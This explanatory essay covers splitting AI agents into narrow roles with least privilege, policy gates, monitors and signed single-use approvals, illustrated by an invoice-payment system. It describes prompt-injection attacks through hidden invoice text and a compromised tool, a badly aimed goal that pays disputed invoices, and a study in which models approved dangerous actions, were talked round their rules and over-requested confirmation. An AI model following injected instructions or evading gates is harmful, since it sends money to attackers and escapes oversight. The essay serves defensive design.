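# Dividing AI systems into agents with narrow roles: read-only monitors, advisory agents and write-only logs

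## What a narrow-role architecture is and where the idea comes from

A narrow-role architecture divides an AI system into components, each with one job and only the permissions that job needs. The alternative is a single agent, a language model that reads, decides and acts by itself, using tools such as a mailbox or a bank's payment interface. The divided design borrows from computer security and accounting, where people have long split sensitive work so that no single party can complete it alone, whether by mistake or through dishonesty.

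### One agent that reads, decides and pays

A hypothetical company uses an AI assistant to handle 10,000 proposed invoice payments a day. The company owes 9,990 of them and should refuse the other 10, for example because the invoice is a duplicate or a forgery. In the simplest design, one agent opens the suppliers' emails, works out what the company owes and sends the money. A wrong payment can go out in several ways.

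The model may just make an error. For example, an agent might drop the punctuation from a German supplier's bill for 1.250,00 euros and read it as 125000. If the same agent also holds the bank credential, it could pay a hundred times too much.

The trouble can also come from outside, through prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Suppose somebody sends an invoice containing an instruction, in white type on a white page, to treat the invoice as approved and use a particular account. A clerk would not see the line, but the model processes it along with everything else. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes the same attack on a travel agent. A user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, a compromised flight-search tool adds a malicious note to its results, and an undefended agent could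 obey the note and authorise a $500 payment to the attacker. The paper compares this to an old weakness in computing, where programs and data share the same memory, so data can end up running as a program. In a language model the boundary between the two is even less clear, because text drives the model's reasoning.

A badly chosen goal can lead the agent to make a bad payment even if nobody attacks it and it misreads nothing. Suppose the company tells the agent to keep the number of overdue invoices as low as possible. A disputed invoice counts as overdue, and the quickest way to clear it is to pay it.

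In each case, only the agent's judgement can stop the email from causing a payment. A better model will make fewer mistakes, but each one will still lead directly to a payment.

### The same work, divided

The divided version of the assistant has six components.

| Component | Takes in | Puts out | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Supplier emails | A form with fixed fields: supplier number, invoice number, amount, due date | No tools |
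| Proposer | The form and the company's purchase orders | A payment proposal | No emails, no bank |
| Payer | Approved proposals only | Bank transfers | The bank credential |
| Monitor | The traffic among the other components | Alarms | Reading only |
| Adviser | A proposal and the documents behind it | A recommendation to a human clerk | No power to approve |
| Log | Entries from the other components | Nothing that an agent can read | Agents can only add |

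A *policy gate*, which is ordinary code outside the model, allows or refuses each proposed action. The company also reserves some cases for the clerk, including any proposal on which the monitor has raised an alarm. A component's *jurisdiction* is everything it may read, decide and change. The payer's jurisdiction includes the bank account but no emails, while the reader's includes emails but not the bank account.

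The roles in the table follow two rules. *Least privilege* means that a component holds only the access rights its task requires, which is why the reader has no tools. *Separation of duties* means that no single party can both propose and approve a sensitive action, which is why the proposer and the payer are separate.

In this version, the reader still misreads 1.250,00 and writes 125000 on the form, but the purchase order is for 1,250 euros, and the gate refuses the proposal because a rule forbids paying more than the order. The white-on-white line still reaches the reader, but the form has no field for an instruction or an account number, and the payer takes account numbers from the company's own supplier file. The disputed invoice is harder to stop. A proposer with a badly aimed goal will keep proposing to pay it, and the gate will stop the payment only if someone has recorded the dispute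 and written a rule about disputes. Otherwise, only the monitor or the clerk can stop it.

A *read-only monitor* observes other components and can raise an alarm but cannot change anything else. An *anomaly detector* is a monitor that flags behaviour unlike a recorded baseline, for example when a supplier who has billed monthly for years bills twice in a day. A *verifier* checks one proposed action or output against a stated requirement, for example that the amount must match the purchase order. An *advisory agent*'s only output is a recommendation to whoever makes the decision. A *write-only log* lets agents add entries but not read, edit or delete them, though the company's auditors can read it.

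People mix up three measures of a monitor's performance because each divides by a different total. Suppose a monitor flags 8 of the 10 harmful actions proposed in one day and 92 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its *detection rate*, the share of harmful actions that it flags, is 80%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless actions that it flags, is about 0.9%. Its *precision*, the share of alarms that concern a harmful action, is 8%. Two checkers have *correlated errors* when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance, as two copies of one model might well do.

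### Role, permission and capability

Much confusion about such systems comes from running together what a component is for, what it can reach and how good it is.

A *role* is what a designer asks a component to do. For a language model it is usually a few sentences in the prompt: extract these fields from this email. A *permission* is what the component is able to do, whatever the prompt contains. The glossary that Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published in 1975 defines it as a form of allowed access, with permission to read as distinct from permission to write. A *capability*, as AI researchers use the word, is what the component is skilled enough to do. (Readers who go to the security literature should know that "capability" has another meaning there. For Saltzer and Schroeder it is an unforgeable ticket which proves that its holder may have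 access to some object, so it is a good deal closer to a permission.)

An agent's role, capability and permissions can differ widely, as they do for the reader in the invoice system. Its role is to fill in a form, but the model behind it could probably draft a convincing payment order or a letter to persuade the clerk. The reader has almost no permissions, and the safety of the arrangement depends on that limit.

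Missing this distinction leads to two mistakes. The first is to treat a description of a role as a restriction, for example by writing "you only read invoices" in the prompt of an agent that still has the banking tool. An injected instruction can override that sentence, whereas a permission enforced by code outside the model does not depend on the model following its prompt. The second mistake is to rely on an agent's lack of skill instead of removing its permission. If an agent has access to the bank's web portal but has never managed to use the menus, the system looks safe until the company installs a better model, and then the agent can make payments without any new permission. A lack of skill can also be the problem, since a monitor with permission to read every document may be unable to recognise a forged one.

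### Origins

The rules behind the table are decades older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about shared computers, on which many users kept files that others were not supposed to see. They reported that penetration exercises on large general-purpose systems had all ended with users getting information without authorization, and that no complete method existed for building such a system without flaws. They offered eight design principles drawn from experience. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still showed the original page to a computer-security class 42 years later, and several of the principles on it apply to the invoice assistant almost unchanged.

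The paper includes least privilege and gives two reasons for it. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators need to audit only the programs that held it. If a wrong transfer leaves the invented company's account, only the payer can have sent it.

Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. The examples given are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only on the command of two people. The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. This is safer because users soon complain if a designer forgets to allow something legitimate, but normal use may never reveal that the designer forgot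 to forbid something. A gate that lists the payments it allows is therefore safer than one that lists the payments it forbids.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object and being suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective part small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. The other principles are open design (security should not depend on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism), least common mechanism (users should share as little machinery as possible) and psychological acceptability (safeguards should be easy enough for people to use correctly).

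Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". That is a concern for narrow-role architectures, which depend on all four. Separating the component that proposes payments from the one that makes them achieves little if some payments bypass the gate, or if the gate is too complicated for anyone to tell what it allows.

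Accountants arrived at the two-key idea as a way to prevent fraud. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, states that no user should have enough privileges to misuse the system alone, so the person who authorises a paycheck should not be the one who prepares it. An organisation can enforce this statically, by declaring two roles incompatible, such as proposer and payer. It can also enforce it dynamically, by checking at the moment of access, for example that two different clerks have approved a large payment before it is released. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which the US Government Accountability Office issues for federal agencies, lists segregation of duties, the auditors' name for the same principle, among the control activities that managers must design.

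The closest ancestor in software is the redesign of OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to remote computers. Its server used to run with superuser privileges, meaning full control of the machine, for as long as a connection lasted. Some of its tasks did need them, such as signing with the server's private key or opening a terminal for a user. But the same process also parsed whatever arrived from the network, so that a bug in the parsing code could hand the whole machine to a stranger. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they cut the program in two. (They call the technique privilege separation, which is easily confused with the two-key principle, separation of privilege.)

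An unprivileged process now handles all network traffic, including packet handling, decompression and the symmetric ciphers. It runs under a user identity that nothing else uses, and until the user has logged in, it has access only to an empty directory in place of the file system. The privileged process kept the private key, the password checks and the creation of terminals. When the unprivileged process requests a signature, it receives the signature but never the key. The privileged process also tracks the stage of the login and accepts only the requests that are valid at that stage. Two requests are valid at the start. After the key exchange, the only valid request is to check a user name, and requests to check a password come after that. The privileged process shuts down if it receives a request out of turn. Provos and colleagues call this process "the monitor", but it grants and executes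 requests, so its counterpart in the invoice system is the policy gate together with the payer.

By their count, which includes outside libraries, 17,589 lines of code (68%) run without privilege and 8,391 (32%) run with it. They changed only about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds, compared with 0.767 before, a difference within measurement error.

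Provos and colleagues estimated that, with privilege separation, two thirds of future bugs would no longer give an attacker extra privileges. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it assumes that bugs are spread evenly over the code. Their better evidence is a review of five serious holes in earlier versions, each of which had allowed someone to become superuser and none of which would have done so with the program split in two. One was in the outside compression library, where no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it, and some were unknown when the team built the separation. This evidence is the designers' own reasoning about past bugs, not a trial against live attackers, but the profession seems to have accepted it. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

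The idea has only recently been applied to AI agents. One version is Eric Drexler's open agency model, which gives planning, assessment and action to separate AI systems. Zhang and colleagues argue for the separation directly from the 1975 principles. In their design, a persistent agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with the outside world. A fresh agent handles each task with the minimum of data and disappears when the task is over, along with any malicious instruction it has picked up. Their threat model is narrower than the invoice company's. They assume that the user's own agent is benign and that the danger comes from external tools and agents, so their model covers the white-on-white line but not an agent with the wrong goal.

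### What the division can and cannot do

A narrow-role architecture limits the damage a bad component can do, but does not make the component good. An attacker who controls the reader through a malicious email cannot access the bank, but can still put false values in the form. For example, a claim for 1,250 euros matches an open purchase order for that amount even if the goods never arrived.

Provos and colleagues conceded that even under least privilege, an attacker may gain whatever privileges the application needs to work. In OpenSSH, someone who exploits a bug after logging in keeps all the rights of an ordinary user. The attacker can also try to exhaust the machine's resources, connect to other machines on its network, or send malformed requests to the privileged process in the hope of triggering a bug. To guard against malformed requests, the designers wanted a small set of valid requests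 and a careful audit of the code that receives them.

By the same reasoning, the payer and the gate in front of it should be the smallest parts of the invoice company's system, and the ones that people inspect most closely. Other components may catch the bad forms that a faulty reader produces, but a faulty payer moves money, and only the log comes after it. Even with these precautions, the company will make some of the 10 payments a day that it should refuse, because some will pass every check.

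## Deciding where to divide the work

A designer could divide the invoice assistant in many ways, but most would slow it down without making it safer. The useful divisions separate text that outsiders can write from actions the company cannot undo. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the underlying rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. The agent's output must also be harmless to whatever receives it, which matters most when the recipient is another model.

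### From inputs to actions

The designer starts by listing every input and who could have written it. Supplier emails are untrusted because anybody who knows the address can send one. Purchase orders and the supplier file, which holds the account numbers, come from the company's own staff, so a stranger would have to break in to change either. The list also includes any text that a model produces from an untrusted source, which is easy to forget. The reader's form is as untrusted as the email it is based on, although its fixed fields limit what it can carry.

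The next list covers the actions, the harm each could do, and whether anyone could undo it. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents that grades every tool by how far its effects can be undone. Some tools change nothing. Others make changes that the system can reverse, such as edits to a file whose old contents it has saved. A third group makes changes that the agent can take back, though outsiders may already have seen them, and a fourth makes permanent changes. L3M lets an agent take a permanent action without review only if a person has limited its reach beforehand, for example by naming the websites it may contact.

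For the invoice company, the list might look like this.

| Action | Likely worst harm | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the form | Wrong values reach the proposer | Yes, by discarding the form |
| Propose a payment | A bad proposal reaches the gate | Yes, until someone approves it |
| Email a supplier | Confidential prices leak | No |
| Change a supplier's account number | Every later payment goes to a thief | The entry, yes; the payments, rarely |
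| Send a bank transfer | The money is gone | Only if the recipient or a bank cooperates |

Changing an account number may not be fully reversible, because the money may leave before a clerk restores the old number. None of the six components has permission to change account numbers.

The designer then follows each untrusted input forward and places a boundary on every route that ends in a harmful action. With a single agent, the model that reads a stranger's email also orders bank transfers, so the route from the email to a transfer is one step long. Separate components therefore have to handle reading and paying. If one component did both, even a strict form would not help, because nothing would force the email's contents to pass through the form.

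The best place to cut a route is usually where the least information has to cross. The payer needs only a supplier number, an amount and a reference, so a cut just before it loses almost no context. Giving the first page of each invoice to one model and the second page to another would lose a good deal of context and block no attack. However, the procedure can miss cases where several permitted steps add up to a harmful one.

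### Six patterns for the boundary

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to arrange such a boundary, each of which relies on code outside the model to enforce it. They think a general-purpose agent built on current language models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern rules out some kinds of task in return for security. They evaluate the patterns by reasoning through ten case studies and do not measure how often attacks succeed.

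In the *action-selector* pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result. A shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. Because no outside data flows back to the model, that data can't inject instructions. However, the designers have to foresee every legitimate request. The invoice company could use the pattern for a clerk's search tool that turns "what do we owe supplier 4471?" into a database query, but not for reading invoices.

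*Plan-then-execute* lets the model see results only after it has fixed its list of steps. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email one named address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third step, though it can change the body of the email. Some steps that look harmless are also dangerous. If the plan is only to find and move files, an attacker could still get the assistant to put sensitive ones on a public network drive. The pattern does not protect against instructions hidden in the user's own request, and it cannot be used for work where the choice of each step depends on the result of the last.

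In the *map-reduce* pattern, a separate, isolated model reads each untrusted document and returns something small, such as a yes or a number. A second step then combines the answers. This step can be ordinary code, or a model with tools if code has first checked that every answer has the permitted form. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent searches a user's files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but he could also get a file counted by submitting a real invoice, and he cannot affect how any other file is treated. The pattern rules out judgements that require comparing two whole documents. Code can still spot a duplicate by comparing invoice numbers, but it will miss a forgery that differs from the supplier's usual invoices only in its wording.

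The *dual model* pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. A privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, ordinary code stores the address under a label. The privileged model puts the label in its tool call, and the code substitutes the real address only when the call goes out, so the privileged model never sees it. The stored value may still be false or malicious. A reply that the quarantined model drafts could contain sensitive data in invisible characters, or a new prompt injection aimed at the user's colleagues. The privileged model also cannot change its plan in response to a document, because it cannot read it.

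*Code-then-execute* takes this approach further. Before it reads any untrusted data, the model writes a complete program that calls tools and passes pieces of text to models without tools. The program can contain loops and conditions, so it suits requests such as telling all of a user's regular collaborators about a holiday, where the number of emails isn't known in advance. The contents of the emails remain open to tampering. The pattern also fails for tasks whose logic the model cannot write before seeing the data.

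*Context minimisation* protects against malicious instructions from the user. The model turns the user's words into a database query, the system deletes those words from the model's context, and the model writes its answer from the query's result. If a customer asks for a quote on a car and slips in an instruction to grant a large discount, the model no longer has that instruction when it writes the quote. The deletion also removes anything useful that the customer mentioned but the query failed to capture.

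The invoice assistant combines map-reduce with something close to the dual model pattern. A fresh reader handles each email, and the proposer sees only the form. Unlike a strictly privileged model, the proposer sees the values on the form, so the fields have to be narrow. If the invoice-number field accepts any text, someone can use it to give the proposer instructions. A limit of, say, 12 letters and digits leaves very little room for that.

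### L3M's splits between writing, running, reading and sending

The patterns mostly keep hostile text away from powerful tools. Eisenach and colleagues apply separation of duties more widely in L3M, where it also means that no process that can read private data may send it out. Applying this rule requires a second pass through the procedure, from confidential inputs to outbound channels.

One way to divide the work is to have one agent build software and another run it. The builder first downloads the public components the program needs, with the network on but without access to the private source code. It then compiles the source with the network off. The runner receives the finished program, identified by a digest, a short code calculated from its exact contents. The runner cannot change the program, has no network access and can write only to one empty folder. If an instruction hijacks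 the builder, the resulting program still doesn't run until the agent in charge of both hands it to the runner. Compilation is the weak point because it can itself execute code, so the builder needs its own sandbox.

A second split protects secrets. A private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access, and a researcher can search the web but sees nothing of the project. They communicate only by mail. Eisenach and colleagues put a limit on what can leak. Let *S* be the private source, *M* everything the private agent mails, *E* everything the researcher sends out, and *Z* the public information. If *E* depends on *S* only through *M*, and *M* always has a length of *k* bytes, then

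*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ *H*(*M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits.

Here *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and *H* is the most that the mail could reveal about anything. A question of 200 bytes can leak at most 1,600 bits, however many web pages the researcher visits. The length must be fixed because a varying length would itself carry information, as would the timing or number of messages. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit.

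A quarantined reader limits how much untrusted text can influence an agent. For example, an agent that sorts bug reports needs information from pages that anyone can write. A small program gives each page to a fresh model with no permissions and asks it one question, and code accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as an answer. A page that hijacks the model can therefore pass at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits to the main agent, but the answer can still be wrong.

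All three splits are optional. L3M will let a person give a single agent both the private source and unrestricted network access.

### The open agency model and its critics

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) makes a case for division to guard against an AI system that pursues its own goals, a different danger from the hostile text discussed so far. It contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. In one, a single agent has internal goals, makes plans that nobody else can read and carries them out. In the other, which Drexler calls an open agency, people prompt models with goals, and the models generate a variety of plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help with the choice. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while independent systems monitor the results and guide revisions.

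Drexler argues that no component has everything it would need to do serious harm. A planner that produces a bad plan cannot carry it out. It has to write the plan in a form that other components can follow, so critics can examine it, and most plans never get used. He concludes that imperfect methods for making AI systems do what people intend become more useful in this arrangement, because one component's failure does less damage.

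Drexler also warns that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". An open agency is a set of roles and relationships, and very capable models could fill any or all of the roles. The invoice company can use the strongest model it can buy as its reader. Drexler accepts that a single agent may be more efficient for a narrow task with fast decisions, such as driving a car. Open agencies suit long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

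In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad proposes a more formal design that separates three tasks: learning about the world and people's wishes, planning, and acting. He argued that this kind of division need not make a system weak, citing MuZero, a game-playing program with a similar separation that he thought could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. He has since marked the draft as largely outdated by his later research programme, Safeguarded AI.

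The most serious objection in the discussion of Drexler's essay is that the whole system may behave like one agent even if no part does. One commenter pointed to misaligned corporations made up of good people, and to regimes whose goals are notoriously hard to change. Another expected components to compete for bigger budgets. A defender replied that deception leaves a record in the logs, that 10 or 20 other models can check each answer, and that people will stop using a model they have caught deceiving them. This is a fair answer to a worry about dishonest components, but the objector had assumed honest ones and was asking about the system as a whole. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) supports the objection in general terms: interaction can make an agent's existing failures more common and can create new ones as agents adapt to each other.

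Suppose the proposer's goal at the invoice company is to reduce overdue invoices, and the clerk's manager counts how many alarms the clerk clears in an hour. The company will then tend to pay disputed invoices, even though the proposer and the clerk have both done what it asked. It would need to check results for the whole system, such as the total it pays on disputed invoices, as well as the work of each part.

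Another complaint was that Drexler had compared his model with a straw man, since a single agent can also publish its plans and work within limits on time and money. That seems right, and it weakens his claims about transparency, but not the case for separating the agent that reads from the agent that pays. A single agent with a spending limit can still send a permitted amount to the wrong person because of something it read in an email.

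Some commenters doubted that an open agency would be fast or cheap enough to compete. The defender answered that models could do the evaluation, so the system need not wait for people, and guessed that the extra checking would take 10 to 20 times the hardware. He thought this was worth the cost wherever the user is accountable for bad outcomes. But replacing the people with models removes some of the human judgement that made the arrangement attractive.

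Another objection was that choosing among plans gives people little control. Someone who could pick the best of four billion plans would convey only 32 bits about what they want, while a plan for an advanced task contains thousands of bytes. Comparing the same number of plans in pairs, with the AI models revising the plans after each choice, would convey about two billion bits. This is a good reason to let critics send plans back for revision, but it doesn't undermine the rest of the model.

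### Measured costs

Most measurements of the drawbacks of dividing work come from multi-agent systems designed to get better results, not to restrict permissions. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 records of runs by seven such systems on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Six experts identified 14 types of failure from about 150 of the records, and a language model then labelled the full set. System design problems, such as agents repeating steps or not recognising when to stop, made up 44.2% of the failures, misunderstandings between agents 32.3%, and missing or faulty checks 23.5%.

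In one run, an agent in charge of a phone app read that the user name had to be a phone number but never told the supervising agent, so the supervisor's attempts to log in with an email address kept failing. In ChatDev, which imitates a software company, the product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive agent's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final decision contributed to a 9.4% rise in the success rate. However, there are no single-agent results to compare with the failure rates, so we cannot tell how much of the trouble comes from dividing the work.

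In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents under a coordinator, agents debating as equals, and a mixture of coordination and debate. They kept the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same throughout, and tested 260 configurations across nine models and six sets of tasks.

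| Tasks | Single agent's mean score | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied enormously. Financial analysis divides naturally, since one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings. In the Minecraft tasks, which don't divide naturally, a single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move the materials and craft the wall in three turns. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third job was necessary.

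Teams also used more tokens, the units of text that models process and companies pay for. Independent agents used 58% more than a single agent, coordinated teams 285% more and the mixed design 515% more. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores on data not used to fit it, but it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of new configurations. The researchers tested no models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the 45% threshold still holds, single agents using better models will now exceed it on more tasks.

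Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents with a coordinator. These figures estimate, from the text of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the amplification measure had no significant effect on performance after they controlled for other differences between the designs.

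In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models with 7 or 8 billion parameters only got worse as the number of agents grew. Models about ten times larger improved up to a point, then declined sharply on reasoning tasks and more gradually on tests of knowledge. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that a single agent with the same tools and information often matches or beats a team at much lower cost. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification of failures that could help developers catch breakdowns between agents early, though its experiments do not cover the full range of real deployments.

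These results apply only partly to a narrow-role architecture. The invoice assistant's components pass short forms instead of holding discussions, so they should need fewer extra tokens than a debating team. But they lose information in the same way, because each component receives only what the form includes. If an email mentions a partial delivery and the form has no field for it, the proposer never receives that information.

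Eisenach and colleagues came closer to measuring how much restricting an agent reduces its success, using 37 command-line tasks with three attempts at each. With Claude Opus 5, the agent L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once when it could run any shell command without review, and 27.0% when it had only tools whose effects were reversible or limited in advance. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, solved 59.5% with its permission checks switched off, but L3M was untuned, so part of that gap is unrelated to restriction. Having a second model review each shell command did not significantly change the success rate, but it required about 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens.

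### When one agent or plain code is better

If no untrusted text comes in, or if nothing the agent can do is harmful, the procedure sets no boundary and one restricted agent is enough. For example, if the invoice company wants a weekly summary of its own purchase orders, an agent that can read the orders and write to one folder can produce it, and splitting the job would only add overhead. A single agent is also better when each step depends closely on the one before, as in the Minecraft tasks, provided that its permissions do not allow it to do anything dangerous. If they do, the company may have to split the work and accept the loss of performance, or keep a person in charge of the dangerous step.

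Plain code is better than a language model for any task whose rule can be written down, such as checking an amount against a purchase order or finding two invoices with the same supplier and number. Code gives the same answer every time and cannot follow an instruction hidden in an invoice. If a supplier can send its invoices as structured data, the company does not need the reader for that supplier. The payer's job is simple enough that it should be plain code from the start.

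## Granting permissions and enforcing them outside the model

### Why an instruction is not a permission

A sentence in the prompt cannot reliably keep the reader agent away from the bank, since an injected instruction can override it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares relying on a model's obedience with the hardware setting that stops a processor from running data as a program. The setting works every time, whereas a model that has learned never to do something complies only with some probability, which depends on its input, and nobody can prove that it will always comply. An attacker can also keep trying. If a model refused 99% of malicious invoices and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent a hundred would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one payment through.

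*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, tested how reliably models obey an instruction that restricts their actions. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 proposed actions five times under the same system prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, and 94.7% of the attempts to get round the rules succeeded. GPT-6 Astra took a bare "please execute this" as approval and never refused outright. The other two were also too cautious on legitimate tasks, where Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28.0% of calls and DeepSeek in 62.7%. Even with the models' randomness setting at zero, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

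The 78.1% probably overstates the danger for a company with a clerk on duty. Jing's headline figures count a request for approval as permission, assuming the agent will approve its own request, so a model that followed the prompt and asked first still counted as permitting the action. A person answering those requests would have stopped some of the operations.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has reached the same conclusion. Its verification standard for AI, which Jing cites, requires application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to enforce access decisions.

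### The permission table

Code can only enforce rules that somebody has written down, and the invoice assistant's rules fit in one table. "Append" means adding an entry without changing or deleting earlier ones, and "execute" means making something happen outside the system.

| Component | Supplier emails | Forms | Purchase orders | Supplier file | Proposals | Approvals | Clerk's queue | Bank transfers | Log |
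|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | read | append | none | none | none | none | none | none | append |
| Proposer | none | read | read | none | append | none | none | none | append |
| Policy gate | none | none | read | read | read | read, append | read, append | none | append |
| Payer | none | none | none | read | none | read, append | none | execute | append |
| Monitor | none | read | none | none | read | read | append | none | append |
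| Adviser | read | read | read | none | read | none | append | none | append |

The log has a column but no row, because it doesn't act on anything. The clerk's queue holds alarms, recommendations and the clerk's own decisions. Each approval contains a copy of the approved proposal, so the payer never has to read unapproved proposals.

Each row shows how much damage one component could do, and each column shows who could misuse one resource. Only one cell contains "execute", and the component in that row has no access to supplier emails. The adviser reads emails and purchase orders, so a hostile email could still influence the recommendation that reaches the clerk, but the adviser cannot approve anything. The table separates permission to read from permission to change. Google's Chrome also makes this distinction, with separate lists of websites that its agent may read and may act on.

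No component can change the table of rules that the gate reads. If the proposer could edit the table, it could remove its other restrictions. Jing's prototype keeps the gate, its policy file and the log in a location the agent cannot write to. It also stores digests of the gate's code and the policy, so that anyone can detect a later change to either.

### From proposal to payment

Suppose the proposer needs to pay an invoice for 1,250 euros. It cannot contact the bank, so it fills in a *typed proposal*, a record whose fields accept only certain kinds of value. The operation must come from a fixed list, which here contains only "pay invoice". The supplier and invoice numbers must have the right format, and the amount must be a whole number of cents. The gate can then check the proposal by comparing values instead of interpreting free text. A computer command can express the same action in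 many ways, so a gate that searches commands for forbidden words will miss some versions of a forbidden action.

The gate then checks that the proposed amount does not exceed what remains on the purchase order, that the supplier is in the supplier file, and that the company has not already paid the invoice. Jing's gate either allows the payment, denies it or refers it to a person. If nobody answers within a fixed time, the gate denies the payment. This prevents the system from paying doubtful invoices when nobody is available to review them, such as on a Friday evening.

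Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, describe a more elaborate gate. It issues an approval only if seven conditions hold:

- The gate has not suspended the agent.
- The requested tool is in the catalogue.
- Sensitive values, such as the payment recipient, come from an acceptable source.
- The policy permits the agent's stated purpose for that tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
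- The agent has already obtained approval for any earlier step the policy requires, such as checking the balance.
- The new permission does not form a forbidden combination with one the agent already holds.

The model supplies the purpose, so a hijacked agent can give a false one. The check only prevents the agent from getting approval for one purpose and using it for another.

The trust score *t* lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.8. After a normal action it becomes *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*), and after a refusal or other anomaly it becomes 0.7*t*. Three anomalies in a row lower it from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second anomaly and loses all its permissions after the third. In the invoice company, a long run of normal payments would bring the proposer's score close to 1, and four refusals in a row would then lower it to about 0.24.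 Someone who sent four forged invoices in quick succession might therefore stop all payments, so the company would want a clerk to be able to restore the proposer's permissions quickly.

If the gate allows the payment, it issues a *single-use approval* tied to the exact content it checked. Otherwise, a component could get approval for 1,250 euros and then change the amount to 12,500, or use the same approval twice. The gate therefore calculates a digest of the proposal and signs it together with an expiry time. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's example policy for a bank, an approval to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

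Jing added both properties only after tests showed the need for them. The first version checked a description of the intended action but not the file that would actually run. In two of seven tests, someone could change the file after approval and delete a decoy. Checking the file again just before execution raised the share of such changes blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. An earlier version also blocked only 77.8% of agents' attempts to reuse approvals. Making each approval single-use raised that to 100%.

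Payment law contains a similar rule for people. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the rules for payment providers, requires the code that authorises a payment to be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to. For a batch, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees, according to a question on the European Banking Authority's website. This would not catch someone moving 10,000 euros from one payee to another within the batch, because the total and the list of payees would stay the same. A company that approves invoices in batches should therefore go further, for example by tying the approval to a digest of the whole file, which would reveal the change.

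The *executor*, here the payer, checks the signature, the expiry time and whether anyone has used the approval before. It then recalculates the digest from the payment it is about to send. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that use a web browser, where a malicious page could show one recipient when the user clicks "approve" and then send the request with another. Its system records the recipient and amount at approval, compares them with the outgoing request, and aborts if they differ. The payer should mark the approval as used before it sends the money. If it crashes between the two steps, the company has to follow up on an unpaid invoice, which is better than paying twice.

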